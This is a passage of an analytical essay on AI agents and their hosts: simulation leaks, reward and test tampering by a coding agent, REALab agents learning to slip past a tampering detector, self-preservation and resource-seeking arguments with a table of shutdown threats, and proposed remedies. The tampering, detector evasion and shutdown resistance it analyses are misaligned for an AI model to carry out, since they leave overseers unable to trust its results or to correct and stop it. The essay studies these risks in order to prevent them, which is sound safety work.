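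*The alternate hypothesis for AIs in virtual worlds*, from the same series, points out that H2 should be worded to cover many patterns of error. Perhaps only the hardware behind one corner of the virtual world is faulty, and an AI that allows every bit its own error rate will notice this sooner than one that assumes a single rate everywhere. The AI's own heavy calculations may also be straining the hardware and causing the bit flips. The post concludes that designers can't let the AI consider this last possibility, even when it is true. An AI that considered it might start theorising about our world and test its theories in dangerous ways, for example by planting something seductive in the virtual world to see whether humans interfere.

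The host can also affect a simulation through channels that the designers included on purpose. *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!* proposes giving an AI preferences only about an abstract sealed room containing a simulated cancer patient and medical equipment. One commenter objected that the AI's motivation includes reality as long as reality has a causal influence on the model. The commenter imagined an AI that wants to win an online shooting game and identifies the other players so that it can unsettle them with embarrassing facts about their lives.

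The objection is right about the game but doesn't apply to the room. In the game, the next state depends on the AI's move a_t and on the other players' moves b_t:

s_{t+1} = F(s_t, a_t, b_t)

In the game, real people choose b_t, so mathematics doesn't determine it, and influencing those people is a way to win. In the sealed room, by contrast, everything that happens follows from the model and the AI's own commands. The coding agent's sandbox is more like the game, because the test server downloads libraries that strangers can change, and other people maintain the time-zone table.

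### Searching for models and finding the host

Designers may not be able to choose which hypotheses a capable AI considers. A comment under Mennen's post argued that such an AI couldn't calculate every consequence of F, so it would probably run simulations of the toy world and look for simplified models that made planning feasible. One of the models it tries might contain both the toy world and our physical world. This model is false as a claim about the mathematical toy world. But if the AI tests it by running a simulation and trying to exploit a leak, the test will succeed, because the simulation runs in the physical world.

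The comment proposed a condition for when this danger is absent. It compares how complex two things are to describe: the toy world alone, and the toy world together with the physical world. Writing K for description complexity, the toy world is

safe if and only if K(toy world) < K(toy world + physical world)

Description complexity, or description length, is the length of the shortest program that produces a thing, in some fixed programming language. A string of 64 characters that repeats "01" has a short description, "print 01 thirty-two times". A record of 64 coin tosses usually has no description shorter than itself. For idealised learners such as AIXI, each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's weight before any evidence comes in, so a hypothesis that takes 20 more bits to describe than another starts with about a millionth of the other's weight.

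Every toy world seems to meet the condition, because adding the physical world can only make a description longer. Any program that describes both worlds can also describe just the toy world, with a few extra instructions to pick it out. The condition is more informative if K(toy world) means the length of the shortest description that doesn't go through the host. It then depends on whether stating the toy world's rules directly takes fewer bits than stating the laws of physics, saying where the computer is and explaining how to read the toy world from its memory.

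For a simple toy world, the direct description is much shorter than one that goes through the physical world. But a toy world fit for designing engines might contain the measured strength of ten thousand alloys at many temperatures. A direct description has to list all those numbers, while one that goes through the physical world could derive them from the laws of physics. Mennen's method of correcting the simulation whenever a real engine fails would add more such detail each time. The changes that make a toy world useful could therefore also make it less safe by this standard.

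Leaks can change the comparison even for a simple world. Suppose the direct description takes 10,000 bits and the one that includes the host takes 50,000. At first, the AI has overwhelming reason to prefer the direct one. If bits then start to flip, the direct description can only list the flips as exceptions, and each flip takes 40 bits to locate if it could have happened at any of about a trillion points in the run. After a thousand flips, the two descriptions are equally long, assuming that the one with the host predicts every flip. A real one would predict them less well, so it would take more flips to close the gap. A toy world could therefore meet the condition at first and still, after enough leaks, lead the AI to believe the host exists. The comment offered the condition as a judgment, without proof, and it works better as a warning sign than as an exact test.

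Someone replied that the AI could be given a fixed picture of what exists, so that it never considers other kinds of world. The commenter answered that no feasible AI built this way could be powerful, because planning with the full rules of a complicated world takes too much computation, and intelligence gets its power from searching through hypotheses.

Commenters on the cancer proposal had the same disagreement. One defender described the AI as a pure planner with a fixed model, for which the room is just a very large formal problem, like factoring a number or finding the shortest path through a maze. A critic answered that an AI that can't correct a wrong model isn't a very good AI. Another critic wanted a proof that every model the AI could form would represent only the room, and thought such a proof would be at least as hard as other ways of confining an AI. Planners with fixed models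 exist, and they can find surprising solutions, since a small set of rules may allow an enormous number of designs. But nobody in either discussion showed that this approach could produce a system good enough to design engines or cure cancer.

An AI that discovers its host doesn't necessarily exploit it. A person who learns that her calculator sometimes misreads a 7 as a 1 stops trusting it rather than looking for sums that benefit from the fault, because she wants the right answer. An AI with a thoroughly abstract goal would likewise treat any effect of the hardware on the simulation as a reason to check the result. The danger comes from an AI that counts whatever the simulation reports as the truth about the toy world. If it tries a million designs and keeps the one with the highest score, a design that gains points by triggering a memory fault will beat one that works as intended. This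 can happen even if the AI wants nothing from the host and doesn't know it exists. Mennen wrote his post partly in response to a genetic algorithm that was meant to build an oscillator on real hardware but evolved a radio receiver instead. He noted that tests in a computer model would have excluded the nearby computers whose signals it picked up. But the model also runs on hardware, which can affect its results in other ways.

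### Engines with agents inside them

Mennen worried mainly about the designs. Suppose the AI's best engine includes a controller that is itself an agent. The AI could build the controller to assume that it lives in the toy world, or to find out what kind of world it is in. The second kind would work out the toy world's physics during the simulation and run the engine sensibly, so the design would look fine. But when people built the engine, the controller would discover a much larger world, with people it could manipulate and computers it could hack. Even if the original AI had no interest in our world, its design could still bring in an agent that does.

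Designers might prevent the AI from producing designs with agents in them, or find a reliable way to detect agents and reject any design that contains one. Mennen's more ambitious suggestion was to let the AI create an agent only if that agent cares about nothing beyond the toy world and builds only agents with the same restriction. This would be necessary if the task were to design better AIs, because such a design inevitably contains an agent. He thought a formal definition of the restriction might allow a controlled sequence of increasingly capable AIs, with humans inspecting each design and deciding whether to run it.

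One critic replied that saying "design it in such a way" is no use without a recipe, or at least a proof that one exists. Otherwise, the critic argued, one could just as well say that designers should make the AI friendly from the start. Mennen agreed that he had no recipe and conceded that building such a restricted optimiser might be about as hard as building a general-purpose AI that reliably does what people want, though his intuition was that it wouldn't be.

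A design can also be dangerous without containing an agent. In an example from *Virtual models of virtual AIs in virtual worlds*, researchers ask for a cure for flu, and the AI designs a virus that makes people almost immune. They test it, see how it works and release it. A few years later it kills everyone. The AI had no goals about people and wasn't trying to deceive them. It solved the problem as stated, because killing everyone also ends flu, and the researchers didn't check what else the virus did. The post infers that the danger grows as the virtual world becomes richer and more like ours, which also makes its designs worth copying.

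### What the engineers would have to get right

On the abstract reading, the AI has preferences only about the states of a mathematical process, and it regards itself as part of that process. Such an AI gains nothing from seizing computers or deceiving its operators, and loses nothing if they switch it off. The objections concern whether anyone could build a physical machine that fits this description, and none of them refutes the conclusion.

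Some requirements look achievable. Engineers can build a simulator that takes no outside input once a run has started, and they can make random hardware faults as rare as their budget allows. It is harder to make sure that the AI's high recorded scores are successes under F. Checking the best designs on different hardware with a separately written simulator would help, because a design that relies on one machine's faults should fail on the other, but this check wouldn't catch a mistake that both simulators share.

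Another requirement is that the AI's indifference to the host be complete. Suppose training produces a goal that is almost entirely abstract:

U = 0.999 U_abstract + 0.001 U_physical

The AI won't give up much engine efficiency for the sake of the second term. But if two designs are equally efficient, and one comes with a note that might persuade the operators to keep the machine running, the second term decides between them, however small its weight. *Simpler, cruder, virtual world AIs* acknowledges this weakness in a related proposal, in which engineers switch the AI off at a set time and the AI cares only about what happens before then. If it cares even slightly about what happens afterwards, it may add something to its output to manipulate people, as long as this doesn't worsen the earlier outcomes it cares about. Designs that depend on indifference generally have this problem, because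 even a small preference can decide between options the agent is otherwise indifferent to.

The coding agent introduced at the beginning meets hardly any of these requirements. Its sandbox takes in files that other people control, it checks its code by running tests on a particular machine, and its instruction is about a stored repository. Its developer could get closer to the abstract reading by asking for a program as output, running that program on a machine the agent can't reach, and ignoring everything else the agent does. If she lets the agent run its own tests and report its own results, she can't count on an abstract goal to keep it away from the machinery that produces those results.

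## Changing the result by changing what computes it

The coding agent can get the message "tests passed" without repairing the library. A program on the test server compares each output with the right answer and reports whether the tests passed, so an agent that can alter this program can make it report success whatever the outputs are. This is tampering, which means getting a better result by changing what computes or reports it instead of doing the task.

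The argument that a goal about a sandbox will lead an agent to tamper has five premises:

1. The goal is about a physical state or a recorded result.
2. The host determines that state or result.
3. The agent's actions can reach the relevant part of the host.
4. The agent's planning, or the search that trains it, finds the route.
5. Taking the route is worth more to the agent than doing the task.

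The argument fails if any of these premises is false. A developer can work on the third by building a better barrier and on the fifth by setting tasks the agent can do, but the first and fourth depend largely on the agent.

### Goals that depend on the host

The first premise is false for a purely abstract goal and clearly true for a goal about the message. An agent whose goal is about what the server computes would gain nothing by forging the message, but it might gain by changing other files on the server. Suppose a failing test expects Lisbon's clocks to be an hour ahead of the time the library gives. The agent could edit Lisbon's entry in the time-zone table, and the server would then actually compute the time the test expects.

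Any score, even in a board game, has to be computed by some sensor or set of transistors. AI safety researchers have inferred that no implementation of an abstract objective is perfectly faithful, because certain sequences of actions physically replace the implementation. That is right if "actions" covers everything anyone could do to the machine. But a chess program that can output only legal moves may have no such sequence available, so the inference doesn't settle whether a particular agent can tamper with its score.

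An agent can sometimes change how its result is computed with only a narrow set of actions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular sequences of moves in the game. A hypothetical agent that could only press the game's buttons might use the bug to set its own score.

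Their paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a number, called a reward, that it receives as it acts. An agent can tamper with the program that computes the reward or give that program false input. The coding agent would do the first by rewriting the comparison program, and the second by getting that program to read a file of saved correct answers instead of the library's outputs. A developer who locks the program but not its input therefore prevents only the first method.

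### Drawing the routes to a result

The third premise is about cause and effect, which a causal influence diagram can represent. The diagram has nodes joined by arrows, and following the arrows never leads back to the same node. A square stands for a decision by the agent, a diamond for the utility it tries to maximise, and a circle for anything else that matters. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

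The coding agent's diagram starts with a square for the commands it issues. An arrow runs from the square to a circle for the library's code, another from the code to a circle for the message, and a third from the message to a diamond, which is worth 1 if the message is "tests passed" and 0 otherwise. Two more circles, for the test program and the server's power supply, also have arrows to the message. A dotted arrow runs from the list of failing tests to the square. If the agent can write to the folder that contains the test program, we have to add an arrow from the square to the test program. There are then two routes to the diamond:

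commands → code → message → utility

commands → test program → message → utility

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use such diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive. Roughly, an agent has one on X if X is a means by which its decision affects its utility. To check, we take a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is optimal for the agent and work out its expected utility, E[U]. We then work it out again with X alone set to the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

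E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U]

Suppose the agent can't repair the code, so its best plan is to rewrite the test program. The message is then certain to be "tests passed", and the expected utility is 1. If the test program stayed unchanged but the agent carried out the rest of the plan, three tests would fail and the expected utility would be 0. Because the expected utilities differ, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the test program.

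Everitt and colleagues prove that the arrows alone determine where such incentives can occur. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows forwards) runs from the decision through X to the utility. The proof of the "only if" half is short. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so changing d makes no difference to the result.

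The diagram "admits" an incentive if at least one set of probabilities that fits its arrows produces that incentive. The arrows show only what can affect what, so many different sets fit them, and an incentive the diagram admits may not be present. Suppose the agent can change only how many tests the test program runs at once. The path through the test program remains, but if every setting leads to the same message, the agent has no incentive to choose one over another. As Everitt and colleagues warn in their paper on reward tampering, a diagram can show that an incentive is absent but never that it is present.

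The path also has to start at the decision. The coding agent would do better if it could guarantee the server's power, but the diagram has no arrow from its commands to the power supply, so there is no instrumental control incentive. The definition also excludes side effects, such as an agent overloading the server and locking out other users when nothing about those users affects its utility.

An incentive also isn't always a bad sign. The honest route of repairing the code runs through the message too, so the diagram admits an incentive on the message even for an agent that can only make repairs.

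*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the method can't compare the strength of two incentives and that it requires knowing the causal structure. The second limit is serious for sandboxes, because leaving an arrow out of the causal diagram amounts to assuming that the sandbox blocks that influence. Before engineers knew about row-hammer, they would have had no reason to draw an arrow from one program's memory accesses to another program's data.

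### Rocks, diamonds and two switches

The rocks-and-diamonds game in the reward tampering paper puts the test program, so to speak, inside the sandbox. An agent moves around a small grid and can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds there and no rocks. At each step, the reward is

R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

Two squares of the grid store the values of θ, and stepping on one of them switches its value between −1 and +1. At the start, the values wrongly reward rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent visits the user, who occupies another square, the values change to the intended ones, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The agent can therefore tamper by stepping on the squares that store θ or by walking around the user to avoid correction.

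A standard agent that acts optimally sets both values to +1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it receives a reward of 2 per step, compared with 0 under the intended settings. This plan maximizes the reward the agent will receive, which is its objective, so the agent hasn't misunderstood anything.

The game makes four of the premises true by design: the reward is a recorded number, the grid determines it, the agent can reach the switches, and using them increases the reward. The example also assumes the fourth premise by considering an optimal agent. A real agent has to find the switches and learn what they do.

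### What agents found in REALab

An agent can have an incentive to use a route it hasn't found. An instrumental control incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose by controlling something, whereas *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) ties intention to the reasons an agent chose its policy. An agent that never discovers that it can edit the test program therefore doesn't intend to edit it, even if the diagram allows for an incentive to do so.

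In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built a three-dimensional game to test whether learning agents would find a way to change their reward by tampering with the mechanism that delivers it. In an ordinary simulated game, nothing in the game can alter the reward on its way to the agent. REALab instead stored each reward as the distance between two blocks in the game world, and the agent learned from whatever that distance was when it took the reading. Moving one block corrupted only the next reading, while moving the other corrupted all later ones.

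In the main task, small apples were worth 1 point each. A large apple, worth 10, lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to gather the small ones first.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of agent on this task. They counted an episode as tampering if the stored reward ever differed from the true reward by more than 10. An agent trained with a secure reward scored 14.8 points on average and crossed that threshold in 6% of episodes, which is a rough estimate of how often it happens by accident. A standard agent that learned from the reward stored in the blocks tampered in 78% of episodes and scored only 1.0. It ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around.

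Other agents learned from a supervisor's approval of each action. The approval already took long-term consequences into account, so these agents maximised only the approval for their next action. They tampered in 18% or 26% of episodes, depending on the learning algorithm. Because they looked only one action ahead, they had no reason to seek out chances to tamper. They gathered apples properly until their path took them close to a block, and then they picked it up.

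The researchers also trained a neural network to detect tampering, penalized the agent when it did, and ended the episode when the network was more than 50% confident. The detector caught every episode with tampering by a standard agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against the detector eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes and got past the detector in 46%. A detector's record against earlier agents may therefore poorly predict how well it detects tampering by an agent trained against it.

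Tampering was easy in REALab because the blocks were in the same world as the apples, and moving them changed the observed reward far more than any apple could. Most of the results were averages of only two training runs. The results show that a standard learning method can find an easy way to tamper without anyone pointing it out, but not how often an agent would find a difficult one.

More recent experiments with small learning agents point the same way. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents received reward for keeping an internal need satisfied. When they could tamper with the signal for that need, all 80 agents across four set-ups did so. In two of the set-ups, only 1 of 20 and 0 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with 20 of 20 when tampering was unavailable. The paper also computed the best possible policy, which tampered once or twice and still reached the goal. Endless tampering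 was therefore not the best plan under this reward, and the agents' failure to solve the task was partly a failure of learning.

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 20 of 20 agents to 4 of 20, after adding a tampering action. Late in training, however, the agents used that action on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. The paper therefore treats the lost performance as its main evidence and how often the agents used the action as weak evidence.

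Kumar and colleagues list conditions that make tampering more likely, and several apply to the coding agent. One is how much a single action can do. One command can start a long program, so tampering that would take a game character hundreds of moves may take the agent only one. Another is how close the feedback is to the task. The agent has to edit files in the repository, and the tests may be in the next folder. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reviews earlier work reporting that agents have disabled checks and falsified intermediate results inside task sandboxes.

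### When tampering pays

An agent that knows a route still has to prefer it to the task. Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting the result is worth 1 to the agent. Honest work succeeds with probability 0.2. Tampering succeeds with probability 0.5 and carries a 0.3 chance of a penalty of size L. The two options are then worth:

honest work = 0.2

tampering = 0.5 − 0.3L

With a penalty of 0.5, tampering is worth 0.35, which is more than the alternative, but with a penalty of 1.5 it is worth 0.05, which is less. The two options are equal when the penalty is 1.

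If the task is impossible, perhaps because two of the four hundred tests require different answers to the same question, an honest attempt is worth 0 to the agent. Tampering is then the better option, even at 0.05. The penalty would have to exceed about 1.67 to make tampering worse than doing nothing. A developer may not know that her tests conflict, so she could set a penalty that works on ordinary tasks but fails on this one. She could also give the agent some credit for correctly reporting a conflict. If that credit is worth 0.1, reporting is better for the agent than tampering.

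The formula assumes that the agent keeps the benefit of tampering even when caught. If operators cancel the false result whenever they catch the agent, and are equally likely to catch successful and unsuccessful attempts, the first term falls from 0.5 to 0.35. A penalty of 0.5 is then just enough to make the options equal.

Greater ability can make tampering either more or less attractive. An agent that can repair the library 60% of the time has little reason to accept 0.35 from tampering. But the same skill may help it find better ways to tamper or avoid detection, as the REALab agent did when it learned to move the blocks in small steps.

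A penalty also has to matter to the agent, and one that arrives the next day won't if the agent's goal covers only the current episode. If the test server computes the penalty, an agent that controls the server may be able to remove it. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) note that a modified reward function might no longer penalize the agent for having modified it.

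### Cutting the path

The main objection to the control argument is that designers can close the route, most directly through isolation. If the server loads the test program from a disk that the agent can't write to, the arrow from the agent's commands to the test program disappears, and so does the incentive to change it. Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defences. Isolation is still useful as long as it holds against the agents it currently contains.

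Designers can also leave a path in the world but stop it from affecting the objective. *Agent Incentives* describes a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It might learn to change users' opinions to make their clicks easier to predict. The designers could instead reward it for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer raise the reward, provided the model correctly predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original preferences.

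Farquhar and colleagues generalise this idea. They pick out a "delicate" part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means, and value each action as if that part had developed as it would under a default action. For the coding agent, the delicate part could be the test program. Edits to the library would count, but edits to the test program would earn the agent nothing, because the calculation would use the test program as the default action would have left it.

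This method removes the agent's incentive to alter the test program, but the agent could still damage it by accident. The method therefore assumes that the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but delicate part to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. A test program that breaks whenever somebody renames a folder isn't stable in this sense. Designers also need a causal model good enough to calculate what would have happened under the default action, since experiments alone usually can't reveal it over more than one step.

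The remedy that Uesato and colleagues tested in REALab separates the action an agent takes from the action it learns about. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the supervisor to score the other. Suppose the supervisor gives 5 for gathering an apple and 0 for grabbing a block, but grabbing a block adds 100 to whatever score the agent reads next. If the agent asks about the action it takes, it reads 100 for grabbing and 5 for gathering. If it draws the two actions separately, each with a 50% chance of being a grab, it reads an average of 55 when it asks about gathering and 50 when it asks about grabbing. The corruption adds 50 to both averages, so gathering still scores 5 higher.

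With this change, the better of the two algorithms tampered in 6% of episodes, the same as the agent with a secure reward, and scored 13.7 points. The proof behind the method assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score for every question. The proof fails if an action raises only the score for questions about that action. The method also needs a supervisor who can accurately judge actions that nobody has taken. In REALab, the supervisor was a network trained on the true rewards, and a human would find this task harder.

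### Judging plans by the present objective

Another remedy changes how the agent evaluates its plans. A standard agent planning at step k adds up the rewards it will receive, R(S_t; θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at a later step t and θ_t is the reward setting at that time. It can raise the total by changing θ_t. An agent that uses its present objective instead adds up R(S_t; θ_k), scoring every future state with the setting at step k. The coding agent would then score a plan by whether the current test program would pass the code the plan produces, so rewriting the program wouldn't raise the score.

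*The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2016 proof by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that self-modification is harmless for an agent that judges futures by its current utility function. "Harmless" here means harmless by that function's standard, so if the function is wrong, the agent may protect the mistake.

The rocks and diamonds example illustrates the difference. One agent evaluates its plans by its present objective and foresees that a new setting would change its later behaviour, so it avoids the user, leaves the switches alone and gathers rocks. It doesn't rewrite its reward, but it prevents anyone from correcting that reward. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present objective would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds.

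The second design assumes that the reward setting affects the rest of the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward depends on the state of the world rather than on later reward settings. The first assumption could fail if other people can read the setting, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. Ignoring future changes also has a drawback, because the agent won't protect its objective from accidental damage.

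An agent that uses its present objective can still give the current scoring program false input. In another version of the game, the agent sees only a few squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to a camera lens. A program that counts visible diamonds would count the fakes. One proposed solution is to base the reward on the agent's own beliefs about where the diamonds are, since an agent that added the fakes can know they aren't diamonds. This works only if the agent's beliefs track the task accurately and the scoring program interprets them correctly.

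*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) turned the idea of a present objective into a working training method. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, the method forecasts training with and without that experience. It scores the two resulting policies with the agent's present estimate of value and discards the experience if including it would lower the score. In the paper's version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. An agent that learned from this would neglect diamonds, so the method rejects the experience.

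Across seven simulated tasks, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. A simpler method that kept the initial reward estimate fixed also did about as well in five of the seven, which suggests that the forecasts mattered mainly where that estimate contained errors. The researchers also prove that if the agent's estimates are within ε of the true values, the method rejects any experience that would lower true performance by more than 2ε, though ε is not guaranteed to be small.

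The method needs some initial data without tampering to learn what honest progress looks like, and in one of the simplest tasks it gave no protection without it. It can also fail if the agent's estimate already favours the exploit. In a task about watering tomatoes, a bucket made every square look like a watered tomato, and the method worked only when its forecasts used a model that tracked the real tomatoes.

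For the coding agent, the initial data could be honest repairs made in a copy of the sandbox where the agent can't reach the test program. A developer who can build that copy could also run the final tests in it, which would block the route she knows about without changing the agent's objective.

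## Keeping the result safe from failures, operators and owners

Suppose the coding agent repairs the library and all four hundred tests pass without any tampering. Its work is over if its goal covered only that run, but if the goal is for the suite to keep passing, anything that could spoil the result still matters to the agent. This is the protection argument, by which an agent could have a stake in its host even if a forged score would be worthless to it.

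*A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, by Baker, Shah and colleagues, identifies threats to data stored for decades at every layer of the host. Manufacturers sold CD-ROMs as reliable for as long as 75 to 100 years, but many last only two to five. Operators delete files they still need, or turn off the air conditioning in a server room. One customer of an online photo service lost all her pictures because she hadn't bought anything within the required period and the company's warnings went to an old email address. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems*, by Rosenthal, Robertson and colleagues, adds that an interruption in funding endangers digital information much more than paper, because somebody has to keep paying for power, cooling and administration.

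Once engineers have dealt with the nearest threat to a server, the largest remaining one tends to be further from the machine. A second disk protects against the failure of the first, and a generator protects against power cuts, but an operator can still type the wrong command. Careful operators still need a budget to run the server, and a court can order even a rich institution to switch it off. An agent that has to keep the tests passing indefinitely therefore seems to have a reason to care about budgets and laws. That much is sound, but it takes further argument to show that the agent should try to control them.

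### Protection without a survival drive

A machine can protect itself or its work even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *Imagine a world where minds run on physics*, a post about a computer that is part of the world it acts on, shows why. The post's world is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state from the present states of the cells around it. In the best-known cellular automaton, the Game of Life, some patterns of cells work as computers.

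The computer in the post has a description of the grid that includes the computer itself. It searches for a proof that returning a certain value would achieve its goal. When it finds one, it puts the value in a register connected to two guns, which fire small moving patterns called gliders. The gliders collide and build whatever the value specifies.

If the goal is an empty grid, the computer returns a value that destroys everything, including itself. If the goal is to make as many copies as possible of a small stable pattern, the computer may dismantle itself for material when material is scarce. If the goal is to move an unknown pattern 100 cells to the right without disturbing anything else, the computer will presumably build something with sensors, although its designer gave it none.

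Protection can arise in the same way. If the goal is that one stable block should still be intact after a million steps, and stray gliders might hit it, the computer is more likely to succeed if it returns a value that builds a barrier. When a commenter brought up Omohundro's drive to protect one's goals, the author replied that these machines have no such drive coded in and don't need one, because a computer with a utility function over whole universes will take possible interference into account when it chooses its action.

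In this example the barrier protects the block, and the computer may no longer exist by the time a glider arrives. Likewise, a goal about the repository gives the coding agent a reason to protect itself only if the repository depends on the agent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that an AI's continued operation has no value for its goal if the task is complete or another system can take over.

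An agent might instead come to value its own operation as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of a person whose only goal is for an agent to shut down. Steps towards shutdown are useful for that goal, so an agent that confuses usefulness with reward will get some reward for each step. It then gets more reward by staying on and taking such steps forever than by shutting down. An agent like this would resist being switched off even if its work were safe without it.

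A commenter called Nesov pointed out a weakness in the cellular automaton model. The computer sticks to its goal only because the post defines its action as the result of an undisturbed calculation. If a glider could flip a cell during the calculation, the computer might return a value whose effects are quite different from those it had proved. The author replied that any AI needs some undisturbed time at the start, and that its one action might be to build a second AI with the same goal and better shielding.

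Nesov answered that the designers would have to make sure the first AI was good enough to do this. If it built a slightly flawed successor, which built another, the flaws could add up to disaster over enough steps. The author agreed and admitted they didn't know how to solve this problem when the laws of physics are uncertain.

The coding agent is in a weak position because its operators can pause it, edit its files or restore an earlier copy at any moment, even while it is working out how to stop them. It can plan its defences only while the host is running it.

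### Taking resources from a region the agent doesn't value

An agent may also want to use its host as a source of resources. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities across regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action a_i for every region i, which changes the region's state from s_i to T_i(a_i, s_i). The agent also divides a pool of resources among the regions. Some actions require resources, and actions can consume or produce them. The agent picks the strategy that leads to the final state with the highest utility.

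Their main theorem uses the idea of a "cheap lunch", which is a course of action in one region that always returns the resources it uses and at some point yields extra. Let u be the highest utility the agent can get outside region i without any resources from that region. If the agent is indifferent to region i, every optimal strategy takes resource-producing actions there as long as three conditions hold:

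1. The agent has a plan b for the other regions, and a cheap lunch in region i that needs only resources b leaves free.
2. The cheap lunch supplies the resources b needs, when b needs them.
3. U(b) > u, where U(b) is the utility of b outside region i.

The proof is that a strategy taking no new resources from region i can get at most u from the other regions, while b combined with the cheap lunch gets U(b). Region i adds the same constant to both totals, so the combined strategy has the higher total.

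Suppose the coding agent gets one unit for each test that passes, and three of the four hundred tests need more memory than its machine has. A university's computers, which form another region, have enough. Then u is 397 and U(b) is 400. If the agent is indifferent to those computers and can use them without a lasting loss, every optimal strategy uses them.

Caring a little about the university wouldn't change this. If the best and worst states of region i differ by at most Δ_i in the agent's utility, a further theorem gives the same conclusion whenever U(b) > u + Δ_i. With Δ_i = 2, the agent still uses the computers, because 400 is more than 399. With Δ_i = 5, the condition fails, so the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

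Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the results with a "Bit Universe", in which every region contains bits set to 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns that bit into a useless X. It can use the unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region.

Suppose the agent's favoured region contains three 0s, each worth 1 if flipped, and a neighbouring region contains three 1s. If the neighbour's 1s are worth nothing to the agent, it burns all three and uses the energy to flip its own 0s. It does the same if they are worth 0.25 each, because it loses 0.75 and gains 3. If they are worth 2 each, it leaves them alone, but only because they are already 1s. If the people living there wanted 0s, the agent would have no reason to go along with them.

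In this model, an agent leaves a region alone if taking its resources would lose the agent more than it gains, or if the agent's best plan doesn't use them. It may also leave the region alone if it cares enough about the region and already likes it as it is. The model also predicts that an agent will trade and cooperate when this gains it more than taking resources by force. For a coding agent that needs memory, asking an operator may well be the easiest way to get it.

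Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the claim about indifferent agents but finds it unsurprising. He compares their indifference to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He also points out that somebody has to set the weights in the Bit Universe, and the human designers could give a large weight to the region where people live. They could also make the agent averse to risk, or make it discount plans that people would probably judge catastrophic. These are fair objections to treating the theorems as a prediction about AI systems in general. Tarsney objects that results with such specific assumptions about regions and resources give limited support to a claim about a wide range of situations.

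The most important assumption for the protection argument is that regions affect one another only through the agent's resources. The next state of region i depends only on a_i and s_i, so a fire in one region can't burn a disk in another. If we represented electricity as a resource that the agent has to keep producing, the theorem would cover some threats to the power supply. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also suggest representing the agent's death as a state in which its actions have no effect, though they call such additions somewhat ad hoc. As it stands, the theorem supports a reason to use the host, but the case for guarding against it needs a separate calculation.

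### What a lower risk of shutdown is worth

Suppose an agent earns one unit for each day the tests stay green, meaning that they all pass. Every day there is a chance q of permanent shutdown, after which it earns nothing. Over N days, it can expect a total of

E = (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)^N

If the daily risk q is 0.1% and the goal covers 1,000 days, the expected total is about 632, and halving q raises it to about 787. If the goal covers a single day, halving q raises the expected total only from 0.999 to 0.9995.

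For short periods, the gain from the safeguard grows roughly with the square of the number of days, from about 0.027 green days over ten days to 2.4 over a hundred. With no end date, the expected total roughly doubles, from 999 green days to 1,999. If the agent had to give up the equivalent of one green day to get the safeguard, it would be worth having only for a goal that covered at least about 64 days. An agent told to make the tests pass today therefore has almost no reason to worry about its operators' budget. This is also a reason to design systems so that the episode ends when somebody opens the box.

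The 0.1% is the combined risk from all layers of the host. The table below divides it up, using invented figures, and shows the expected total over 1,000 days as the agent removes the threats one by one, starting with the nearest.

| Threat | Daily chance | Expected green days once this threat and those above it are gone |
|---|---|---|
| Disk failure | 0.050% | 787 |
| Loss of power | 0.020% | 864 |
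| Operator switches it off | 0.015% | 929 |
| Budget cut | 0.010% | 975 |
| Court order or new law | 0.005% | 1,000 |

Removing the nearer threats makes the outer ones more important. If the agent dealt with the operators first, it would gain about 42 green days. If it secured the disk and power first, dealing with the operators would gain it about 65, because the server would be more likely to last long enough for them to matter. This is the strongest version of the protection argument, since each threat the agent removes gives it a slightly better reason to deal with the outer ones.

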